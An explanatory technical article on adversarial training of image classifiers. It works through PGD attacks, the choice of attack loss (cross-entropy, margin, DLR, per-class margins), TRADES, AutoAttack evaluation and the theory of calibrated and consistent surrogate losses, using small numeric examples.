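# Adversarial training against several attack losses, and the gaps a single loss leaves

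## How adversarial training works and where the attack's loss enters

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each input slightly to make the model fail, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered input. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than fifty published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and found that the most robust defences were all variations on adversarial training.

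The attack looks for altered inputs that increase a loss function, a number that is higher when the model's answer is worse. Attacks can use different loss functions, and these do not always lead to the same altered inputs. A model trained against only one may remain vulnerable to attacks that use another, which is the reason to train against several. This gap varies considerably between models and is sometimes close to zero.

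### Decision regions and the perturbation budget

Given an image, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The images for which a class has the highest logit make up its decision region, and two regions meet where their classes tie for the highest logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order.

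Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a classifier has four classes. One particular image shows a cat. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes someone makes to its two pixels, let the logits be

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{cat}} &= 3.0 - 0.05\,\delta_1 + 0.02\,\delta_2 \\
z_{\text{dog}} &= 2.0 + 0.04\,\delta_1 - 0.03\,\delta_2 \\
z_{\text{horse}} &= 0.5 + 0.01\,\delta_1 + 0.05\,\delta_2 \\
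z_{\text{truck}} &= -1.0
\end{aligned}
$$

The unchanged image has the logits 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so the model classifies it as a cat. Real networks are nonlinear and real images have thousands of pixel values, but the arithmetic below is the same.

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example as a valid input that the classifier gets wrong even though it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of an input the classifier gets right. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, distance is usually measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, so that "no pixel changes by more than 8/255" (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment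 Studies*).

In the two-pixel example, this budget is the square where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ each lie between −8 and 8. At the corner (8, −8), the dog logit is 2.56 and the cat logit is 2.44, so there are adversarial examples at that corner. They fill a triangle covering about 0.6% of the square. The horse and truck logits do not exceed the cat logit anywhere in the square. An attack has to search because random changes would miss the triangle more than 99 times in 100.

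### The inner search and the weight update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ a loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses. If the worst-case loss on an image is close enough to zero, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

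Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the attack approximates it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues conjectured to be about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. Despite the name it climbs. From a random starting point inside the budget it repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big( \delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}), y) \big) \Big)$$

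where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj moves the result back inside the budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm that only means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

Suppose PGD attacks the cat image from the random start (3, −7) with step size 2. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. At the start, the logits are 2.71, 2.33, 0.18 and −1.00, and the probabilities are 0.559, 0.382, 0.045 and 0.014, so the loss is −log 0.559 = 0.581. Its gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, weighted by $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class. This is (0.559 − 1)(−0.05) + 0.382 × 0.04 + 0.045 × 0.01 = 0.038 for the first pixel and −0.018 for the second. PGD keeps only the signs, plus and minus, so the step leads to (5, −9). That is outside the budget, so PGD clips it to (5, −8). The loss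 is now 0.681, but the cat logit is still 0.15 higher than the dog logit. A second step leads to (7, −8), where the dog logit is 0.03 higher and the attack has succeeded.

The network then updates its weights on the altered image, treating $\delta$ as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when $\delta$ is a true maximiser. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training. The weights have changed by the next time the image is used, so the search for $\delta$ starts again. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Ten steps are now common, and by Bartoldson and colleagues' count a training iteration then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

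### Why the search needs a stand-in loss

The attacker's real aim is misclassification, which either happens (1) or does not (0). Along the path above, this value is 0 at (3, −7) and (5, −8), and 1 at (7, −8). Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the border between two regions, where the value jumps and has no gradient, so an attack at (3, −7) that used only this value would have no direction to move in. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that training has the same difficulty with the weights, and that the usual solution is a smooth surrogate loss. This substitution is well founded for the weight update. Whenever the network errs, the correct class has at most half of the probability, so its cross-entropy in base-2 logarithms is at least 1. Lowering the average cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the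 error rate.

For the attack there are several candidates. With $z_y$ for the logit of the correct class, Croce and Hein give the two most common ones as

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Cross-entropy (CE) takes every class into account. The margin loss, also known as the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss, compares the correct class only with its strongest rival, and it is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Croce and Hein added a third, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

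$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. The numerator is the margin again. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so multiplying all of them by ten leaves the loss as it was.

An attack can also fix a wrong class $t$ in advance and maximize the per-class margin, $z_t - z_y$. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) use this loss in their MultiTargeted attack, described in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each restart of PGD targets the next wrong class until every wrong class has been targeted. Croce and Hein also use a per-class form of DLR, with numerator $z_y - z_t$ and denominator $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$.

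The unchanged cat image has logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog, 0.5 for horse and −1.0 for truck. Its cross-entropy is −3.0 + log(20.09 + 7.39 + 1.65 + 0.37) = 0.384. The margin is 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, and DLR is −1.0 / (3.0 − 0.5) = −0.4. The per-class margins are −1.0 for dog, −2.5 for horse and −4.0 for truck. The table compares these values with those for the same logits multiplied by ten and those at the point (7, −8), where the model's answer changes to dog.

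| Loss | Unchanged image | Same logits × 10 | At (7, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.384 | 0.00005 | 0.770 |
| Margin | −1.0 | −10 | +0.03 |
| DLR | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Per-class margin (dog, horse, truck) | −1.0, −2.5, −4.0 | −10, −25, −40 | +0.03, −2.32, −3.49 |
| Per-class DLR (dog, horse, truck) | −0.31, −0.77, −1.23 | −0.31, −0.77, −1.23 | +0.01, −0.79, −1.19 |

The column of scaled logits shows why DLR was introduced. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the model's predictions, but it reduces cross-entropy almost to zero and shrinks its gradient. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples still exist.

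### TRADES

The losses so far all refer to the correct class. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a training method, TRADES, whose attack ignores it. The search compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, and looks for the change that drives the two furthest apart. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$. The full training problem is

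$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big( f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta) \big) \Big]$$

The cross-entropy term trains the model to classify clean images correctly. The KL term, weighted by $1/\lambda$, trains it to keep its predictions stable under attack. Some versions swap the two arguments of the divergence, which Zhang and colleagues allow.

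In the two-pixel example, the divergence is 0 at the unchanged image and 0.11 at (7, −8). Zero is the lowest value the divergence can take, so its gradient at the unchanged image is also zero, and PGD could not move if it started there. TRADES avoids this by adding a little random noise before the first step. The search needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. If the network already misclassifies an image, though, the search maximizes the divergence from that wrong prediction.

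Raising $1/\lambda$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With $1/\lambda = 1$, Zhang and colleagues got 88.64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.14% under a 20-step PGD attack. With $1/\lambda = 6$, they got 84.92% and 56.61%. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses $1/\lambda = 6$ for its TRADES baseline.

### Three separate choices of loss

A robust model's training attack, weight update and final test each use a loss. These losses can differ, although the min-max formula shows a single $L$. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy for both the attack and the update, then tested with PGD on cross-entropy and on the margin loss. TRADES maximises the KL divergence in the attack and minimises cross-entropy plus KL in the update. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES and tracked progress with 40 PGD steps on the margin loss because that took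 little compute. They took their final robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a more compute-intensive test that tends to give a result about one percentage point lower.

The attack and the update can use different losses. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) remark that most work uses the same loss for both. They varied the two separately, training networks with cross-entropy, KL and the margin loss in the attack and combining each with the ordinary update and with the TRADES update. An attack on cross-entropy can thus be paired with a KL update, or the reverse. Training against several attack losses therefore requires changing only the attack.

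### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. True robust accuracy counts an image only if no change within the budget could fool the model. No practical attack can establish that for a large network, because an attack that finds no failure may have missed one. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

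Croce and Hein put AutoAttack together to make such numbers comparable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on the per-class DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again with nine target classes.
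- Square Attack, a random search that tries up to 5,000 altered images and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two attacks can leave the same robust accuracy while breaking different images, and only the combined count shows this. Of 49 published models, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper had reported, and 13 dropped by more than ten percentage points. The TRADES model fell from 56.61% under PGD to 53.08% under AutoAttack. Some of that drop comes from better step sizes and some from other losses, but the total doesn't show how much each contributes.

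AutoAttack has since become the standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on it in *RobustBench*. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 98 robust models there for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. A perfect score is probably out of reach. In a small study by the same group, people also misread roughly one in ten of the images AutoAttack had altered, because the changes had made the original label a poor fit.

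Accuracy under AutoAttack is also only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model. For this reason, Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations with attacks designed for a particular defence.

A test can run several attacks on each image, but training repeats its search on every image in every pass through the data, so it usually maximizes only one loss. In the two-pixel example, PGD on the horse margin alone would move toward the corner (8, 8), where cat still leads by 0.68. The network would then train on that harmless image and not on the corner it classifies as dog.

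## Why a high loss is not always a misclassification

An attack can find the exact maximum of its loss and still produce an image that the model classifies correctly. Robey and colleagues trace this problem to the difference between minimising an upper bound and maximising one. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it is a suitable way to update the weights. Maximising it does not guarantee a misclassification, because the bound can be high even when the model's answer is right.

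*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* concludes that the attacker and defender should optimise different functions. The defender can keep cross-entropy, but the attacker needs a function whose maximum is a misclassification whenever one exists. The game is therefore non-zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game the attacker would maximise the same function that the defender minimises.

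### A ten-class example

Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two outputs a classifier could give for altered versions of one image. With ten classes and their small constant set to 0.01, the outputs are as follows.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Probabilities of the other eight classes | seven at 0.10, one at 0.09 | all near 0 |
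| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Margin loss | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

If both altured images lie within the budget, an attack that maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the adversarial example at B. The margin loss ranks B above A. It can be computed from the probabilities, because the difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With more classes and a smaller constant, the cross-entropy of A grows without limit, while that of B approaches log 2, or 0.69.

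Dividing the softmax formula through by the correct class's term shows where the high loss comes from:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

Each wrong class adds a term to the sum in the cross-entropy loss, and the term is 1 when that class ties with the correct one. At A, nine wrong classes fall just short of a tie, and their terms add up to 8.09. At B, a single wrong class is slightly ahead of the correct one and contributes 1.04. The loss is therefore higher at A, but only B is misclassified, because the prediction depends only on which class scores highest.

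Whether A or B has the higher loss also depends on the scale of the logits. If all logits are twenty times larger, the cross-entropy is 0.79 at A and 1.17 at B, so the attack would pick B instead of A. The predicted class at each point stays the same.

A and B are invented outputs, and the conflict matters only if a network can produce both within the same perturbation budget. Robey and colleagues also give a three-class linear model that shows this can happen. In that model, the input that exactly maximizes cross-entropy is still classified correctly, even though an adversarial example lies within the budget. Neither example shows how often trained networks behave this way.

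### The range in which cross-entropy leaves the answer open

Some cross-entropy values are enough to tell whether an example is misclassified. If the loss is below log 2, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. If the loss is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/K. The other K − 1 classes then share more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K and the prediction is wrong.

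With K classes, a cross-entropy loss between log 2 and log K can come from either a correct or an incorrect prediction. In this range, the correct class has a probability p between 1/K and 1/2. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, each other class has (1 − p)/(K − 1), which is less than p, so the prediction is correct. If one other class has all of it, that class has 1 − p, which is more than p, so the prediction is wrong. The width of this range is log(K/2), which is 0.41 for three classes, 1.61 for ten and 6.21 for a thousand.

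Suppose an attacker finds the image with the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget. Every adversarial example has a loss of at least log 2, so if this maximum is below log 2, none exists within the budget. If the maximum is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the image is itself an adversarial example. The attack can miss an adversarial example only if the maximum lies between log 2 and log K, and the network classifies that image correctly but misclassifies another image within the budget that has a lower loss.

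A point where the loss reaches its maximum can still be a misclassification when that maximum lies inside the band. The two-pixel example has four classes, so its band runs from 0.69 to 1.39. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is 0.82, at the corner (8, −8), and the network does answer "dog" there.

With two classes, the band disappears. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin loss, so it rises whenever m rises. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses the more general fact that any loss that never increases as the correct class's lead grows is highest where that lead is smallest. Exact attacks on cross-entropy and on the margin loss therefore have the same worst image.

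With two classes, PGD takes the same steps on cross-entropy as on the margin loss, because the cross-entropy gradient is a positive multiple of the margin-loss gradient and PGD uses only the signs. The steps can differ only where the multiple is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Apart from that numerical problem, training a two-class model against both losses would add nothing to training against one.

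### What a low worst-case loss still guarantees

If the attack finds the exact maximum, the highest cross-entropy within the budget, divided by log 2, is an upper bound on the worst-case error, even if the image with the highest loss is not an adversarial example. Training then lowers a valid bound on the share of images an attacker can get misclassified. In this case, Robey and colleagues' claim that replacing the error with a surrogate loss "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier is too strong.

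The bound can be very loose. An image whose worst case is output A adds 3.2 to it (2.21 divided by 0.69) even though no attack can make the model misclassify that image, while an image whose worst case is output B adds only 1.03 even though an attack can. Images that were never at risk may then influence the weight update most. In practice, PGD may also stop below the maximum loss, in which case the loss it returns is not a bound.

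Measurements in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) give an idea of how loosely loss tracks misclassification. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a small convolutional network trained in three ways: on clean images, adversarially with a budget of 0.1, and adversarially with a budget of 0.2 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Durgule took 3,000 test images that each network classified correctly and recorded the cross-entropy at each of 20 PGD steps, with a budget of 0.1.

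The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440 after the last step. But at a budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, while the network trained at 0.2 had 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

This comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The study shows that a loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to accuracy at another, but it is weak evidence that two models with similar losses can differ in robustness under the same attack.

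The figures at 0.1 are more useful for judging the bound. Dividing the mean losses by log 2 gives upper bounds of 56% and 63% on the share of attacked images the networks misclassified. Judging by the clean and robust accuracies, the actual share was between 11% and 15%. The step at which the answer first became wrong separated the three networks more clearly than the loss did, as expected, because it measures misclassification directly.

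### Maximising the margin for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues' replacement for the attacker's loss is the per-class margin, $z_j - z_y$. Their Proposition 1 concerns the best result over all wrong classes and all allowed changes:

$$(j^*, \delta^*) \in \underset{j \neq y,\; \|\delta\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; \big[\, z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \,\big]$$

If this highest margin is positive, $x + \delta^*$ is an adversarial example. If it is negative, the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

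If the highest margin is positive, class $j^*$ has a higher logit than the correct class at $x + \delta^*$, so the network gives a wrong answer there. If it is negative, all the other margins are negative too, so the correct class has the highest logit and the network is right under every change within the budget. If it is zero, the answer depends on how the classifier breaks ties, a case the published proof leaves out.

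Because the order of the two maximisations makes no difference, an attack can search once for each wrong class and keep the best of the K − 1 results. In the two-pixel example the logits are linear, so each search has an exact solution at a corner of the square. The highest margins are +0.12 for dog, −1.78 for horse and −3.44 for truck. The dog margin is positive, which confirms the adversarial example at (8, −8). With a budget of 6 instead of 8, the highest margins would be −0.16, −1.96 and −3.58. All three are negative, so the image would have no adversarial example.

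Taking the best class for each change, and then searching over the changes, gives the ordinary margin loss. An exact maximum of that loss would serve just as well, so the proposition gives no theoretical reason to split the search by class, but there is a practical one. The ordinary margin loss has a kink wherever a different class becomes the strongest rival, while each per-class margin is as smooth as the network itself.

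Gowal, Uesato and colleagues had already justified their per-class attack for linear models. Proposition 1 applies to any classifier but requires exact maximisation, which gradient search on a neural network does not achieve. With an inexact search, a positive margin still proves that the network misclassifies the input the attack found, but a negative margin may only mean that the search stopped too early or reached a local maximum that is not the global one.

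The effect is small but measurable. Robey and colleagues ran BETA, the per-class attack they also use for training, with 30 steps and a single start on nine leading models from RobustBench. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. In a test set of 10,000 images, BETA therefore missed at least 3 to 17 images for which AutoAttack found an adversarial example and exact maximisation would have found one too.

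### The dispute over calibrated losses

Even with a perfect attack, the defender's loss could lead training to the wrong classifier. A loss is *consistent* if driving its average to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum too. *Calibration* is the corresponding requirement at a single input. In ordinary classification, the two requirements are equivalent when training can choose any classifier. Common convex losses (those whose graphs never bend downwards), such as the two-class form of cross-entropy, meet both.

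Robust classification replaces the loss and the error with their worst values within the attack budget. Since 2020, several groups have disagreed about which losses still qualify. Most of their results are for two classes, where the same image within the budget maximizes both cross-entropy and the margin loss. The dispute is therefore about the loss used to update the weights, and it would remain even if the attacker could always find the worst image.

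Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Where both classes are about equally likely, a convex loss is lowest on average when the score (the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's) is near zero, and an attacker can most easily push inputs with such scores across the boundary. They proposed a family of non-convex losses that penalise scores near zero. In one simulated example, 10.4% of the points were close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable after training with a convex loss, compared with 1.2% after training with a non-convex one.

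The original paper also claimed that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this by constructing data on which no continuous loss is consistent for linear models, even if it is calibrated. They agreed with Bao and colleagues about convex losses and extended the negative result to neural networks with one hidden layer. Robey and colleagues describe the paper by Awasthi and colleagues as a challenge to the result on convex losses, but it challenged only the claim that calibration implies consistency.

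Bao and colleagues then published a corrected version, in which they withdrew the claim about consistency, repaired their definition of calibration and kept their main results. They also added that convex losses can be calibrated when label noise is low enough that no input has two nearly equally likely classes.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, objected that both groups had counted a score of exactly zero as an error whichever label was correct. If an input has each label half of the time, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero. This convention counts that score as wrong every time, although always answering with one class would be wrong only half of the time. Convex losses therefore fail under this convention even without an attacker. Meunier and colleagues used a convention without this flaw and allowed every possible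 classifier, but they still found that no convex loss is calibrated. Consistency requires calibration, so no convex loss can be consistent either.

An exact condition came from Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Writing $\phi(\alpha)$ for the loss at score $\alpha$, they proved that a loss is consistent for robust two-class problems if and only if

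$$\inf_{\alpha} \; \frac{\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)}{2} \; < \; \phi(0)$$

When both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot meet this condition, because its average at two opposite scores is never below its value at zero. The ρ-margin loss meets it because it is 1 for scores of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, so its average at ρ and −ρ is 0.5, compared with 1 at zero.

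In their counterexample for convex losses, two classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attack budget is large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest possible. A classifier that favours one class by 0.01 at the centre and the other by 0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach a point where the answer is wrong. Yet its worst-case cross-entropy is only 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking 0.01 towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

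This does not contradict Awasthi and colleagues' result that no continuous loss is consistent for linear models. Frank and Niles-Weed let training choose any classifier, and a loss that is consistent in that setting can fail when the model must be linear.

Whether convex losses fail depends on the data. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the counterexample "fairly atypical". If the data have a probability density, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. The ball example does not meet this condition, because always predicting the first class is as good as always predicting the second. Frank also bounds how fast the robust error falls as the loss approaches its minimum, including for convex losses on data where they are consistent.

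The difficulty disappears if some classifier makes no robust errors. Meunier and colleagues proved that any loss of this kind that is calibrated for ordinary two-class problems is then consistent for robust ones. Photographs are probably close to that case when perturbations are small, though CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may fall short of it, because people often misread the altered images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

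For more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives guarantees for losses built from the ρ-margin loss and a negative result for convex losses. The guarantees bound how far a classifier's robust error can be above the best its model family allows, given how far its loss is above the minimum. This makes them more useful in practice than consistency, which applies only in the limit as the loss approaches its minimum and so guarantees nothing about a network that stops training before reaching it.

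## How different attack losses reach different sides of a decision region

If an adversarial example exists, any exact maximum of the margin loss is one, but PGD only climbs from its starting point and may not reach such a maximum. The decision region around an image usually borders several others, and the gradient of the loss determines which border PGD approaches. In the two-pixel example, the attack on the horse margin uses the whole budget without leaving the cat region.

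"Different sides" can mean three things. Two losses may lead to different wrong classes, or to the same wrong class by changing the pixels in different directions. Two runs on the same loss may also end far apart because they started from different random points. Most studies measure only one of the three.

### Where each loss sends the search

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

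$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction that raises the logit of class $i$ fastest relative to that of the correct class. An attack on cross-entropy therefore follows an average of these directions, weighted by the probability of each wrong class. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) derives the corresponding formula for attacks with a fixed target class.

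The margin loss keeps only the term of the strongest rival, and the per-class margin keeps only the term of its target. DLR is less obvious. While the model's answer is correct, its gradient is proportional to

$$(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y) \; - \; |\mathrm{DLR}| \, (\nabla z_{\pi_3} - \nabla z_y)$$

where $r$ is the strongest rival and $\pi_3$ the class with the third-highest logit. DLR thus moves towards the strongest rival and away from the third class. Close to the border its value approaches zero, and its direction becomes the same as that of the margin loss.

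In the two-pixel example with a budget of 8, the losses give these directions at the unchanged cat image:

| Loss | Gradient | Corner that PGD reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.027, −0.011) | (8, −8) |
| Margin, and per-class margin for dog | (0.090, −0.050) | (8, −8) |
| DLR | (0.026, −0.025) | (8, −8) |
| Per-class margin for horse | (0.060, 0.030) | (8, 8) |
| Per-class margin for truck | (0.050, −0.020) | (8, −8) |

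Attacks with different target classes can move an input in the same direction. The attack targeting truck also finds the adversarial example at (8, −8), because the truck and dog directions have the same signs.

The class with the highest logit after the correct one is not always the class with the nearest border. For a linear classifier, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the distance to the border with class $i$ is

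$$d_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y\|}$$

The numerator is the gap to be closed for class $i$, and the denominator is the rate at which it closes. Their proof uses Euclidean distance, but the same argument works for an $\ell_\infty$ budget if the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The distances in the two-pixel example are then 1.0 / 0.14 = 7.1 for dog, 27.8 for horse and 57.1 for truck, so only the dog border lies within a budget of 8.

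Suppose the truck logit were more sensitive to the pixels, say −1.0 + 0.30 δ₁ + 0.25 δ₂. It would still be the lowest logit for the unchanged image, but the truck border would be 4.0 / 0.58 = 6.9 away, closer than the dog border. With a budget of 7, the model could mistake the image for a truck but not for a dog. PGD on the margin loss, starting from the unchanged image, would go to (7, −7), where cat still leads dog by 0.02. PGD on cross-entropy would go there too, because truck starts with a probability of only 1.2% and so has little weight in the average. Only the per-class attack on truck would go to (7, 7) and succeed.

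### Two sides and two random starts

Gowal and colleagues use an even smaller example to explain why a per-class attack can beat an ordinary one. The input is a single number, the classifier is linear, and there are three classes, of which class 0 is correct. Within the budget, class 2 overtakes class 0 near the left end of the interval, while class 1 gains on class 0 towards the right but never catches up. The published example is a diagram, and these numbers fit it, with a budget of 1:

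$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.8\,\delta$$

The margin loss at each δ is the higher of the two lines, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. PGD climbs to δ = 1 from any start to the right of zero, and the answer there is still correct, with a margin of −0.2. It climbs to δ = −1 from any start to the left, and the answer there is wrong, with a margin of +0.3. A uniformly random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two such starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

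A per-class attack with the same two runs always succeeds. The run for class 1 stops at the right end and fails. The run for class 2 follows a single straight line that rises to the left, so it reaches the left end and succeeds wherever it starts.

In the harder variant, the lowest point of the V is close to the left end. The per-class attack still never fails, but two random starts succeed only 25% of the time, which means about 13% of starting points lead to the error.

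The choice of loss can also matter when the starting point is the same. With the numbers above, cross-entropy is lowest at δ = 0.89 instead of 0, because the steeper class 2 line dominates the average over most of the interval. From δ = 0.5, PGD with small steps moves right on the margin loss and left on cross-entropy. It finds the error from about 95% of starting points with cross-entropy and from 50% with the margin loss.

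### Random linear classifiers

To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers of a one-dimensional input, with weights and biases between −1 and 1. The input was zero, the budget was 1, and the correct class was the one with the highest logit at that input. They counted only the cases in which some allowed change to the input caused an error.

With three classes and two random starts, ordinary PGD on the margin loss found an error in 96.16% of these cases. It always succeeded on classifiers for which both wrong classes were within reach, and it succeeded on 92.39% of those for which only one was. Given these rates, about half of the cases had only one reachable wrong class.

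This split depends on the directions in which the two wrong classes gain. If they gain in the same direction, the margin loss rises that way from every starting point. If they gain in opposite directions and both are reachable, there is an error at each end. PGD can fail only if they gain in opposite directions and only one is reachable. With more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer of the wrong classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues call having few reachable classes "the hallmark of good classifiers", so adversarial training may produce the kind of model on which a single margin-loss attack misses the most errors.

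### Theorem 3.1 and its limits

Gowal and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 extends the argument to linear classifiers with any number of inputs. For a classifier with C classes, C − 1 per-class runs always find an optimal attack if the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The proof uses the shapes of the losses for a linear classifier. The margin loss and cross-entropy are convex functions of the input, like the V above, so they can have several local maxima at the edge of the allowed set, and gradient ascent reaches whichever one its starting point leads to. Each per-class margin is linear, and a linear function has no local maximum over a convex set that is lower than its global maximum. Each per-class run therefore reaches its global maximum, given enough steps, and the highest of the C − 1 results is the maximum of the margin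 loss.

"Optimal" here applies to the margin loss, and so to finding an error, but not to cross-entropy, which can have its maximum at a different input. A second theorem needs the classifier to be linear only within the budget, which is more realistic for a neural network.

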